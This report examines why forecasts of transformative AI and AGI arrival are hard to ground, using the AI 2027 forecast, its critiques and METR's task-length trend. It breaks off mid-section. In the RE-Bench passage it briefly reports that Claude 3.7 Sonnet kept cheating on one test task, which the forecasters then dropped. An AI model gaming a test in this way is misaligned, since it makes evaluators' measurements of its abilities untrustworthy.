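# Why expert estimates of when transformative AI will arrive are hard to ground

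## What a timeline estimate claims and what its author cannot see

A timeline estimate gives a date, or a probability for each of many dates, for the arrival of a stated level of artificial intelligence, usually transformative AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI). Transformative AI changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy set that threshold in 2016, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recount in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review from the research organisation RAND. AGI matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Forecasters disagree on exactly where each threshold lies, so an estimate means little without its definition.

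Someone estimating when AGI will arrive knows only some of the work that remains, cannot tell how much other work there is, and has no finished example to learn from. An engineer estimating when a bridge will open, by contrast, has a list of the remaining jobs and has seen other bridges finished.

### Reading a spread of dates

A single year doesn't show how sure a forecaster is, so careful forecasters give a spread of probabilities. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029, 8% in 2030 and 7% in 2031, spreads another 40% thinly over the years from 2032 to 2055, and leaves 10% for later dates or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2028. The median, the point by which arrival is as likely as not, is the end of 2031, because the first five figures add up to 50%. The 80% interval, which leaves 10% on each side, runs from the start of 2028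 to the end of 2055.

All three summaries describe the same belief. The forecaster who calls 2028 the most likely year also thinks there is an 85% chance that AGI will not arrive that year. The distribution is lopsided because AGI cannot arrive earlier than today but could be delayed indefinitely, and the long tail of late dates makes the median later than the mode.

Newspapers have confused these numbers. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published the scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026 several newspapers reported that its authors had pushed their dates back. According to the group's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, the newspapers had compared an old mode with the output of a new model, so part of the apparent delay came from switching statistics. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the scenario's authors, did move his median from 2028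 to the end of 2030.

A headline date can also depend on a condition. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert on a standing panel put AGI at 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Those figures assume that AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert considered 80% likely. Multiplying by that 80% gives roughly 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, so AGI becomes as likely as not some years after 2050. These results are rough because they combine medians from separate answers. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, recommends that anyone short of space give two points on the curve, such as the 20% and 80% years, instead of the median alone.

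### Time left as work divided by pace

Any such spread rests on some view of how much work remains and how fast it will go. In its barest form:

time left = (L + U) / r

L is the work left on problems the forecaster can list, U is the work left on problems the forecaster has not seen, and r is the pace of work. L and U are measured in years of work at today's pace, so r = 1 means that pace continues and r = 2 means it doubles. The formula is a simplification made for this report. It assumes that researchers work through the problems one at a time and at a constant pace, but real laboratories work on many at once and may speed up as their AI tools improve.

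A forecaster might list three years of work, think that unseen problems could add zero to ten years, and not know whether the pace will hold or double.

| Unseen work (U) | Time left at today's pace (r = 1) | Time left at double pace (r = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3 years | 1.5 years |
| 5 years | 8 years | 4 years |
| 10 years | 13 years | 6.5 years |

The estimate ranges from 1.5 to 13 years even though the forecaster knows L exactly. Studying L more carefully would hardly help, since a one-year error in L changes the estimate by at most a year. Two forecasters can also agree on the date while disagreeing about both the amount of unseen work and the pace. An estimate of four years follows from five years of unseen work at double today's pace, or from one year of unseen work at today's pace.

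The forecaster must weight the table's cells to turn its range into probabilities. If all six cells are equally likely, the chance of arrival within four years is one half. If the forecaster instead thinks ten years of unseen work is as likely as the other two values combined, that chance drops to three in eight, even though no measurement has changed.

Modest risks also add up within U. If there are five possible problems, independent of one another, each with a 40% chance of being real and adding three years, then each is more likely absent than present, and a forecaster who sets every input to its median gets U = 0. Yet the chance that all five are absent is 0.6 to the fifth power, about 8%, and the median for the total is two problems, or six years. The AI Futures Project similarly warns that setting every parameter in its own model to its median can produce a date quite different from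 the median of many runs with randomly drawn inputs. The "new" date in the newspapers came from setting every parameter to its median.

An estimate can also be too late. U cannot fall below zero, but L can be too large, for instance if one method solves several listed problems together, and r can rise. Eli Lifland, who also co-wrote *AI 2027*, wrote in July 2022 that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks), one in mathematics and one in general knowledge. He moved his median estimate for AGI from 2060 to about 2050.

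### How a problem stays unseen

Sometimes nobody has thought of the problem. Nobody can give a current example from AI research, because any problem they could name would already be on the list of known ones. A forecaster can look at how often comparable projects ran into unexpected problems and how long those problems delayed them, but people can disagree about which projects are comparable.

In other cases, people know about a problem but not how hard it is to solve. One example is the supply of training text. Sarma and colleagues cite an estimate that developers will use up the stock of high-quality, human-written public text sometime between 2026 and 2032, and they treat it as an open question whether synthetic data can fully replace it. A forecaster can list that problem and allow two years for it. If it takes six, the other four years belonged in U. Research can help in these cases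 before the main work starts, because a small trial gives some idea of the difficulty.

Researchers may also discover some problems only after solving earlier ones. Nobody can learn how an AI system goes wrong in the third week of a project until some system gets through the first two. An arrival date can therefore recede while the work goes well, because researchers may finish a year's worth of listed problems and uncover two more years' worth in the process. Undiscovered problems also make partial success hard to interpret. Sarma and colleagues observe that a system ahead of people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it, depending on what the remaining 20% contains.

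### Calculated inputs and judged inputs

A calculated input is a number derived from data by a stated rule, so anyone with the same data and rule would get the same number. A judged input is a number someone chose because it seemed right. For example, the rate at which a test score rose over the past three years is calculated. Whether it will keep rising at that rate is a judgment, and the choice to measure three years rather than six is often one too.

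Published estimates mix model results with the author's own judgment, sometimes in a single line. In January 2026 Lifland adjusted the results of a detailed model of AI progress to reach his own forecasts. His median for an automated coder (AI for which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding) was about a year and a half later than the model's. His median for AGI was about a year and a half earlier, because the model left out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy.

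Calculating an estimate doesn't guarantee that it is accurate. Adamczewski re-examined a large survey of AI researchers in which earlier analysts had fitted a smooth curve to each person's answers. One respondent had given an event a 90% chance of happening within 150 years, but the fitted curve put the chance at 99.98%. Nobody had judged the event that likely, and the fitting had changed the odds 777-fold.

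A judged probability is not arbitrary either. It expresses how strongly someone believes something, and a choice between bets can define what the number means. Someone who puts 30% on AGI by 2035 should be equally willing to bet on that or on drawing a red ball from a bag in which 30 of the 100 balls are red, if the prize is the same. The probabilities must also be consistent, so the chance of AGI by 2040 cannot be lower than the chance by 2035. Where events recur often enough, anyone can also check whether a forecaster is calibrated, meaning that about three in ten of the events given a 30% chance happen.

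Some people are measurably good at forecasting. Most superforecasters earned the name by finishing in the top 2% for accuracy in one year of a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran, as Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*. Earlier research they cite found that these forecasters kept up their performance over several years of geopolitical questions, so their accuracy was not just luck.

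AGI has not arrived, so nobody has a scored forecast of it, and Sarma and colleagues caution that good calibration on short, well-specified questions may not carry over to a vague one decades out. The careers charity 80,000 Hours reviewed the views of five kinds of expert in *Shrinking AGI timelines* and concluded that none of the forecasts seems especially reliable, so they neither rule AGI in nor rule it out for the near future. Such forecasts can still be useful, because a ministry that accepts a 10% chance of AGI within three years has reason to act differently from one that accepts 0.1%. Even when an estimate is largely judgement, people can debate its quality by asking what the forecaster has seen, whether the numbers are consistent with each other, and how the same person did on nearer questions.

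### The same word for different events

Some disagreement disappears once forecasters define the event they are predicting. For the Forecasting Research Institute panel, AGI must be commercially available and cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. In every mainly non-physical occupation, it must also outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. This definition excludes a system that its developer keeps in the laboratory, as well as one that costs ten times as much as staff.

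Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, when organisations put it to use, and when the economy measurably changes. A researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 may both be right. The lag can be long. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the sector first adopted electricity, though software spreads much faster than wiring.

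An estimate of when transformative AI will arrive can depend on how much its author expects AI capabilities to raise economic growth. Forecasters often define the term as a tenfold acceleration of economic growth. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists to suppose that by 2030 AI surpasses people in most cognitive and physical tasks. Even then, the economists forecast US growth of about 3.5% a year by 2050, compared with the 2.5% that the typical respondent expected without that assumption. An economist with this view could see AI reach that level by 2030 and still conclude that transformative AI, under the growth definition, had not arrived.

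Sarma and colleagues conclude that definitions account for "some, but not all" of the disagreement. They don't measure how much, and by their own account language models drafted most of the text, so the claim needs support from elsewhere. One of their illustrations is also weaker than it looks. In the survey that Adamczewski reanalysed, the median date for machines doing every occupation is more than sixty years later than the median date for machines doing every task. Sarma and colleagues explain that the later date requires economic deployment as well as capability. But in the wording that Adamczewski reproduces, respondents estimate only when such machines "could be built". A machine that can do every task can presumably do every job, so much of the gap seems to come from how the question was phrased.

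Better evidence comes from people who answered the same question. Murphy and colleagues asked their panel whether AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts put the probability above 81%, and another quarter put it below 30%. Across all the panel's questions that let experts give a range, differences between experts made up 51% of the total variation, and each expert's own uncertainty made up the other 49%. Those questions cover AI's uses and effects broadly, so the split for AGI dates alone could be different. Adamczewski's tables bear on AGI more directly. Researchers estimated how many years it would be until there was an even chance of machines doing every task. The 15th percentile answer was 7 years, and the 85th was 50.

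Even forecasters who share a model can disagree by years. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was December 2030 and his co-author Lifland's was January 2035, though they used the same definition and had the same model available. For the earlier milestone of an automated coder, the AI Futures Project attributes their difference largely to a few inputs. Kokotajlo estimates that the length of task AI can complete currently doubles every 4 months, while Lifland estimates every 4.5. Kokotajlo also thinks that an automated coder could be less reliable than Lifland assumes, and that the tasks it must take over are shorter.

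## The AI 2027 forecast and its entry for unknown problems

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), the forecast behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates when a leading AI company will first have a superhuman coder. It gives a separate estimate, in months, for the work left on unseen problems. Most timeline estimates include that work only implicitly, within a wide interval. Professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch put their own numbers into the same model.

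A superhuman coder can do any coding task that the company's best engineer can. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of it as it has human research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget, and each copy must finish tasks 30 times faster than the best of those engineers. People may still decide what to research.

The forecasters built two models. The simpler one extends a measured trend in the length of tasks that AI can complete. Lifland gives significantly more weight to the other model, "benchmarks and gaps", because it explicitly accounts for the differences between scoring well on tests and doing real work at an AI company. It starts from the date when AI reaches a top score on a set of research-engineering tests and adds the months needed to get from that point to a superhuman coder. It then shortens the total, on the assumption that AI will speed up AI research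 along the way.

In April 2025 this model gave a median of 2028 with Lifland's inputs, 2027 with Jurkovic's and 2032 with FutureSearch's. Jurkovic's 80% interval ended in 2044, and the other two intervals extended past 2050. All of these dates assume no large catastrophe, deliberate slowdown or serious supply disruption.

### The starting date

The tests come from RE-Bench, a set of seven tasks from METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do. One task is to make a piece of low-level code run faster, and another is to train the small language model GPT-2 to answer questions. Lifland and Jurkovic used five of the seven. They dropped one because an AI with many tries could succeed on it by luck, and another because Anthropic's model Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cheating on it.

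The median human scored 0.12 after two hours and 0.66 after eight. The best AI of early 2025 scored about 0.6 when it could keep the best of many attempts. The forecasters counted the tests as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human would average in eight hours.

To date that event, they fitted a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the record scores:

score at time t = C / (1 + e^(−k(t − m)))

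C is the ceiling that scores approach, k sets how steeply they climb, and m is the date when they reach half the ceiling. Nobody can reliably estimate C from the early part of such a curve, so the forecasters chose a distribution for it, with a mean of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The fitted curve reached 1.5 during 2026, but that date depends a good deal on the ceiling. If C is 2.0, the curve passes 1.5 about 1.1/k years after its midpoint. If C is 1.75, it takes about 1.8/k years, and if C is 1.4, it never reaches 1.5.

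The simulation uses a range of saturation dates chosen by each forecaster, with this fit as one influence. Lifland and FutureSearch gave an 80% interval from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic gave August 2025 to November 2026. They expected saturation to come slightly later than the fit implied, because METR had reported no new record in the first quarter of 2025.

A physicist who writes under the name titotal fitted the curve without choosing a ceiling in advance, and it levelled off close to the scores AI had already reached. Taken literally, that would mean AI never saturates the tests. Lifland answered that such a low ceiling made no sense, because reference solutions to the tasks already score 1.0. He was right, but his answer confirms that the date depends on the forecasters' view of the ceiling as well as on the data.

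titotal had a larger complaint, that the RE-Bench step served no purpose if the forecasters were going to pick the date by judgement anyway. The authors replied in December 2025, in *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, that they "basically agree". They had been short of time, and they left the step out of their next model.

### Seven gaps

An AI that saturates RE-Bench can do self-contained jobs that take a skilled person about eight hours, with a scoring program to check each attempt. Lifland and Jurkovic list seven gaps between that AI and a superhuman coder. Each gap ends at a milestone that includes everything before it and adds something harder, so the AI has to cross the gaps in order, and the total time is the sum of the months for each gap. The table gives each forecaster's median in months of progress at the 2024 pace, with the 80% interval in brackets.

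| Gap | What the AI must newly handle | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Projects that take people about a month | 18 [2, 144] | 16 [1, 125] | 12.7 [1.7, 48] |
| Engineering complexity | Codebases of over 500,000 lines | 3 [0.5, 18] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 11 [2.4, 33.9] |
| Feedback loops | Vague instructions, no ready-made tests | 6 [0.8, 45] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 18.3 [1.7, 58] |
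| Parallel projects | Several codebases that interact | 1.4 [0.5, 4] | 1.2 [0.5, 3] | 2 [0.7, 5.3] |
| Specialisation | The exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 [0.5, 6] | 0.4 [0.1, 2] | 2.4 [0.5, 4.7] |
| Cost and speed | 30 times the copies, each 30 times faster | 6.9 [1, 48] | 6 [1, 36] | 13.5 [4.5, 36] |
| Other task difficulty gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 [1, 30] | 3 [0.5, 18] | 14.7 [2, 58.8] |
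| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

Lifland and Jurkovic calculate the first gap from other inputs. An AI's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it completes at a stated success rate, here 80%. In the middle of Lifland's range, the horizon is a little under 3 hours when AI saturates RE-Bench, and it needs to reach about 90 hours. That takes five doublings, or fifteen months at three months each. The simulation draws all of these numbers at random from their ranges and gives a median of 18 months. But the doubling time is largely a judgement, since the forecasters say they "intuitively aggregate" three adjustments to the measured trend to get it.

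Lifland's reasoning on feedback loops has more steps and less data. AI systems of the time did better on RE-Bench when they could try repeatedly and keep the best result. He guessed that doing without this would add 1 to 18 months. He also guessed that this step would cover only 5% to 50% of the distance to work that is really hard to check, but that crossing the earlier gaps would already have taken AI 50% to 90% of the way. He had OpenAI's model o3-mini combine the ranges, got 0.8 to 45 months, and thought the answer looked about right. The multiplication is correct if the three ranges are independent and lognormal, but all three are guesses.

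For specialisation, the whole of Lifland's printed reasoning is that it "feels a little harder than parallel projects".

The cost-and-speed gap has the most data behind it, because the research group Epoch had tracked how fast the price of a given level of AI performance falls. Even so, Lifland reported in December 2025 that he had reasoned about it wrongly. He should have asked how much extra labour the company gains, which he put at 27,000 times. With that correction, one set of data would have given him about 9 months and the other about 22, compared with his original median of 6.9.

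For every gap except the time horizon, the simulation draws from a lognormal distribution, which has only positive values. Its median is the square root of the product of the interval's two ends, so Lifland's range of 1 to 30 months for the last gap gives a median of √30, or about 5.5 months. The mean is much higher, about 13 months, because a few draws are very large. FutureSearch's printed medians don't match this formula. Its range of 2 to 58.8 months for the last gap would give a median of 10.8, so the simulation may have used a lower figure than the 14.7 in the table.

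The simulation also correlates the draws at 0.7, because Lifland and Jurkovic think the difficulties are probably related. A run in which one gap proves hard therefore tends to have other hard gaps too. If the draws were independent, high and low values would partly cancel and the total would look more certain than it should. Perfect correlation would make the ends of the intervals add, giving Lifland's total a range of 6 to 295 months, and the range at 0.7 is somewhat narrower.

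### The entry for unknown problems

In the formula from the introduction, the first six gaps mostly belong to L, the listed work, and the seventh is U. The split is inexact because the long upper tails of the first six also allow for listed problems that turn out to be much harder than they look.

The forecasters define each of the first six milestones by a skill that a test could in principle measure, although nobody has built tests that hard. The seventh milestone is the superhuman coder. The estimate for this last step covers whatever time remains after the sixth milestone, so nobody can check it until a superhuman coder exists.

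The entry's full justification in the summary table is "Accounting for unknown unknowns". Lifland and Jurkovic explain most of their other numbers in an appendix, but for this entry they give only the numbers. Jurkovic's estimate of 3 months, with a range of 0.5 to 18, is the same one Jurkovic gave for engineering complexity and for feedback loops. FutureSearch's text for this entry repeats its text for the feedback-loops gap word for word, possibly because of an editing mistake. The text covers, for example, planning and how often AI agents consult RE-Bench's scoring program.

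Dan Schwarz's *Superhuman Coders in AI 2027 - Not So Fast* (2025), which sets out FutureSearch's side of the forecast, gives a different reason. His leading candidate for an unforeseen difficulty is communication between AI agents. Even on a narrow job such as speeding up one piece of code, a team has to decide which approach to try first, who does which part and how to fit the results together. The worry is sensible, but a problem he can name is not wholly unforeseen, so FutureSearch's 14.7 months seem to cover both this problem and problems nobody has thought of. Schwarz doesn't say how much of that time is for each.

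The entry for unknown problems makes up about 13% of Lifland's summed medians, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These shares are approximate because medians don't strictly add, as in the introduction's example of five possible problems. Applying the square-root rule to all of FutureSearch's intervals lowers its total to about 55 months but leaves the entry's share at 20%.

The entry for unknown problems also accounts for some of the disagreement between the forecasters. FutureSearch's total is 37 months longer than the average of the other two, and over 10 of those months come from this entry. Only the feedback-loops gap contributes more.

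Schwarz calls feedback loops the biggest disagreement. He argues that if people need six months to do a software task, building an AI that can do it can hardly take much less than six months, because people need that long to produce examples or check the AI's output. Since many people can produce examples at the same time, the argument supports a minimum of roughly six months but doesn't by itself support 18 months.

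Lifland treats the engineering complexity of a bigger codebase as a few more doublings along the existing trend, while FutureSearch thinks changing 20,000 lines in a codebase of 500,000 is a different kind of task from making a small change and may need a new way of training. They also disagree about how fast prices will fall. A thirtyfold drop takes about 10 months if prices fall fiftyfold a year, which is Epoch's median trend, and about 18 months if they fall tenfold a year, which is closer to what FutureSearch expects.

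Lifland partly accepts the argument about feedback loops. He writes in the forecast that easily checked benchmarks have repeatedly improved faster than he expected, while the effects on real work have been smaller than he expected. But he argues that an AI able to finish month-long projects must have handled many vague sub-tasks along the way.

### Speed-ups and the weight of the entry

The 42.5 months in Lifland's column are months of progress at the 2024 pace. The forecasters expect the pace to rise as AI takes on more of the research. Lifland's median is that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress (better methods, as opposed to more computing power) 8.5 times faster, and Jurkovic's is 5.5 times. When AI saturates RE-Bench the gain over 2024 is still modest, between 5% and 60%. In between, the speed grows with u, the fraction of the total gap that AI has crossed:

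speed at u = 1 + (a − 1) × ((b − 1) / (a − 1))^u

Here a is the speed at the start and b is the speed at the end. If a is 1.1 and b is 8.5, the speed halfway is 1.87. The published code left out the steps that subtract 1 and add it back, so it gave 3.06 instead, which made AI in the simulation speed up research too early. The authors found the error because of titotal's critique.

In the original model, half of AI progress comes from better algorithms and half from growth in computing power, which AI does not accelerate. When algorithms improve 1.87 times as fast, AI therefore progresses about 1.4 times as fast overall. Since that pace depends only on the fraction of the gap crossed, the speed-ups shorten every gap by the same proportion. A rough calculation with Lifland's median inputs and the corrected formula reduces his 42.5 months to about 26 calendar months, and his 5.5 months for unknown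 problems to a little over three. This calculation leaves out the slower growth in computing power and research staff that the forecasters assume from 2028 or 2029.

This treatment also relies on the judgement that AI will speed up work on unseen problems as much as work on listed ones. An unseen problem that AI couldn't help with would take as long to solve as it would without AI.

Three calendar months is small compared with the effect of changes elsewhere in the model. In May 2025 Lifland revised the model, drawing on suggestions from another critic, Peter Johnson, and his median moved 15 months, from December 2028 to March 2030. The largest change moved the median by 8 months. It took better account of diminishing returns to research, so that each further step of progress requires doubling total research effort. Other changes concerned the growth of research staff and computing power.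 Two smaller changes affected how fast time horizons grow, and therefore the size of the time-horizon gap, but they moved the median by only about a month each, in opposite directions. None of the changes he listed altered the entry for unknown problems.

Lifland and Jurkovic put the effect of the coding error at about nine months, roughly three times the calendar time that the entry for unknown problems adds. However, *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines* shows that this figure comes from the companion model that extends task length. The same rough calculation gives about four months for the benchmarks-and-gaps model.

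Lifland's median date therefore depends much more on how fast he thinks research will go than on his allowance for unknown problems. The allowance matters more for the later dates in his forecast. He gives a 10% chance that unknown problems will take more than 30 months at the 2024 pace, or about 18 calendar months at the average pace in the calculation above, which is more than the whole May revision.

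### Whether crossing gaps reveals more of them

A commenter on the forum LessWrong argued that the whole method is unreliable because people are bad at judging in advance which abilities a job requires, so they discover more gaps once AI has crossed the first ones. This is the case from the introduction in which the predicted arrival date moves later even though the work is going well.

One of the forecast's authors replied that with earlier benchmarks it was generally clearer beforehand that an AI with a top score would still be nowhere near superhuman coding or AGI. The author accepted that forecasters should be careful, given that some people once thought chess would require general intelligence.

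The objection can be put in numbers. Suppose each month of work on a known gap uncovers a fraction q of a month of new work, which uncovers more in turn. A list of L months then grows to

L + qL + q²L + … = L / (1 − q)

and the unseen part makes up exactly the fraction q of the total. Lifland's entry is 13% of his total, which amounts to setting q at 0.13, so that ten months of work on known gaps uncovers a little over one month of new work. FutureSearch's entry corresponds to a q of 0.20 and Jurkovic's to 0.09.

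If q were 0.5, Lifland's 37 months of listed gaps would bring another 37 months of unseen ones, and his median would move about 19 calendar months later, using the same rough conversion as above. Neither the commenter nor the author suggested a value for q. The reply does give a reason to expect fewer surprises than before, which is that RE-Bench tasks resemble real AI research much more than chess does. But a forecaster can't tell from that resemblance whether q is 0.1 or 0.5. Someone could get evidence on q by finding past forecasts that listed the obstacles left after an earlier benchmark, then counting how many more researchers later had to add.

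### The defence of judged inputs

titotal's broadest objection was that people shouldn't base life decisions on a model that has neither a strong conceptual justification nor a good record against data. Benchmarks and gaps has many inputs and few data points to test them on. titotal considered it too complicated for the evidence, and also found its parts inconsistent. Lifland's estimate for engineering complexity, for instance, assumes that doublings take about three months at that stage, whereas in the runs where growth keeps accelerating they would already take much less. In *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, the authors allow that this criticism "might be true".

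They largely defend the complexity of their approach. They agree that a simpler model is better, other things being equal, but a forecaster who leaves out a factor would still have to adjust for it by feel, and readers wouldn't see the adjustment. This is a good defence of having an entry for unknown problems at all, because without one the model would assume those problems add zero months, which none of the forecasters believes. Schwarz, whose dates are years later, also prefers this kind of model to an unaided guess, because people can change one number at a time and see how the result changes.

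The authors argue that people rely on a timeline when making life decisions, whether or not they write one down. Someone who goes to law school gives up a lot now for a career that lasts decades. Anyone who ignores AGI when making that choice is in effect assuming that it is far away, while anyone who avoids every long commitment is assuming that it could be close. The authors therefore consider a flawed model combined with intuition better than intuition alone.

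titotal also thought that the graphs and code made the forecast look more rigorous than it was. The authors replied that they had tried not to overclaim, but in December 2025 they added a disclaimer. It says that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment" and that this is unavoidable, because "there simply isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively".

The AI 2027 forecast is probably right that nobody can predict a superhuman coder from data alone. That justifies using judgement, but it gives no reason to prefer 5.5 months to 14.7. Critics can dispute the steps in Lifland's estimate for the feedback-loops gap, as Schwarz did, but the estimates for unknown problems have no steps to dispute. Their three medians differ almost fivefold, from 3 months to 14.7. Such a wide spread among people using the same model and the same definition suggests that none of them had much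 evidence. The forecasters have since stopped dividing the distance into separate gaps, and their next model allows one optional gap of any size.

They also partly accept titotal's criticism that even these wide intervals understate the uncertainty, but say their overall forecasts allow for more of it than the model does. Lifland's overall median in April 2025 was 2030, over a year later than the model's December 2028, mostly because he thought factors outside the model were more likely to cause delay than to bring the date forward. FutureSearch moved its median from January 2032 to November 2033 because, according to Schwarz, governments may intervene, and AI companies may stumble or may not make superhuman coders their first priority. In both cases, this adjustment moved the median more than the entry for unknown problems did.

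## Extending the trend in task length measured by METR

The simpler of Lifland and Jurkovic's two models starts from the length of task that AI could complete in early 2025, extends the growth METR has measured in that length, and calculates when it will reach the level required for a superhuman coder. The AI Futures Project has called METR's measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", as Transformer reports in *Against the METR graph*. The model's starting length and much of its growth rate come from METR's data, but the forecasters had to choose the length required for a superhuman coder themselves.

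### How METR measures a time horizon

METR pays skilled professionals with an average of about five years' relevant experience to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, METR defines the length as the geometric mean of the times these people took when they succeeded, an average that one very slow attempt doesn't distort much. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, AI systems then make six attempts at each task, and a program scores each attempt.

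METR predicts success from the logarithm of task length with a logistic curve, as Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* sets out. That is equivalent to:

success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here h is the 50% horizon, the task length t at which the success rate is one half, and b sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the system Lifland and Jurkovic started from, had a 50% horizon of about an hour and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes, which makes b roughly 1. The same curve gives that system a 20% chance of completing a four-hour task and a 99% horizon of only 36 seconds.

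In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objects that a 50% success rate doesn't show whether a model performs reliably. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. It expects the 99% horizon to grow about as fast as the 50% and 80% horizons, which have grown at similar rates. If METR is right, models will reach any given task length at 99% reliability a constant 6.6 doublings later than at 50%, or about two and a half years later at 4.5 months per doubling.

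The horizon is based on how long tasks take people, though it is often misread as the time an AI can work alone. AI systems usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. A system with a two-hour horizon can also be reliable on some two-hour tasks and fail at others, rather than having a 50% chance on each. When GPT-5's horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes, it always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

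### The measured slope

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, possibly faster since 2024. In January 2026, METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 and measured 14 of the systems again.

| Period of the trend | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
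| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The two task sets give similar trends over the whole period partly because METR reused the old figures for systems from before 2023. For later systems, the new tasks made the trend steeper by lowering the horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raising GPT-5's by 55%. METR thinks the added tasks probably come from a slightly different range of difficulty, since it had no rigid rule for choosing them.

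The slope is calculated, but it depends on the choice of tasks and period, and that choice makes a large difference over a long extrapolation. The time horizon would take about five years to grow from 15 minutes to one month of human work if it doubled every 196 days, and a little over two years if it doubled every 89 days.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated a doubling time of 4.5 months, with an 80% interval from 2.5 to 9. They used their judgment to weigh the seven-month doubling time since 2019 against 3.5 months since 2024, as METR then measured it, and 2.5 months on a separate coding benchmark. The longer trend rests on more data, but the recent one may describe current methods better.

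### The judged endpoint

The forecasters count in working time, so a work-month is 160 hours and a work-year is 2,000. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need an 80% horizon of about 1.5 work-months, with an 80% interval from 16 hours to 2 work-years. Lifland estimated 10 work-years, with an interval from one work-month to 1,200 work-years.

Jurkovic pointed out that METR's human testers have a horizon of only about 90 minutes on the same tasks, because they fail many of the longer ones. An AI could therefore overtake people at a lot of coding well before its horizon was years long.

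Lifland first thought a task length of six months would be enough, measured on real work done by the best engineers. He then raised the requirement about twentyfold because METR's tasks are easier than that work. They come with clear feedback, for example, and the testers don't know the code they are working on. On problems in METR's own software, such testers took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintain it. Some of METR's scoring is harsher than in real work, which is a reason to lower the requirement, but he gave that less weight.

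Lifland's twentyfold increase is roughly how this model accounts for unseen problems, and it also covers several of the gaps that the other model lists separately. Twentyfold is 4.3 doublings, so at 4.5 months per doubling it adds about 19 months.

In general, if the doubling time is constant:

time needed = doubling time × log₂(finishing length / starting length)

The logarithm is the number of times the starting length must double. From a starting length of 15 minutes, it takes 9.3 doublings to reach one work-month, which is 640 times as long, and 16.3 doublings to reach 10 work-years, which is 80,000 times as long.

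The starting length has since changed. Early in 2026, the best AI had an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes by METR's measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) is an update that METR published on 20 November 2026. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report that the update found a doubling time of about 3.6 months. The table uses both starting lengths and both doubling times.

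| Finishing length | From 15 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months | From 70 minutes, doubling every 4.5 months | From 70 minutes, doubling every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 work-month | 42 months | 32 months | 26 months |
| 10 work-years | 73 months | 63 months | 51 months |
| 1,200 work-years | 104 months | 94 months | 75 months |

Lifland's highest finishing length is 15,000 times his lowest, but the corresponding dates in the first column are only 62 months apart because the trend is exponential. If he set the requirement ten times too low, the date would be 15 months later at 4.5 months per doubling. A forecaster can therefore be very unsure what a superhuman coder requires and still give a fairly narrow range of dates.

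Under the same assumption, the doubling time matters more than the endpoint. Over Lifland and Jurkovic's interval for the doubling time, reaching tasks of 10 work-years takes from 41 to 147 months, a spread of almost nine years.

The November update also gives a later starting point. Faisal reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take people about a work week. If that is a 50% horizon, and the 80% horizon is a fifth as long, as in METR's original results, the starting length is 8 hours. At 3.6 months per doubling, the 80% horizon then reaches one work-month in early 2028, 10 work-years in the spring of 2030 and 1,200 work-years in the spring of 2032. With the original starting point, the dates were September 2028, the spring of 2031 and late 2033. If the 80% horizon is a tenth as long as the 50% one, the newer dates are one doubling, or 3.6 months,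 later.

### Whether the growth stays exponential

Lifland and Jurkovic didn't assume constant growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance that it would be exponential, 45% that it would be faster and 10% that it would be slower. Jurkovic's figures were 50%, 40% and 10%. In the faster case each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, and in the slower case 10% more. Starting from 15 minutes, with a first doubling of 4.5 months, the three cases give:

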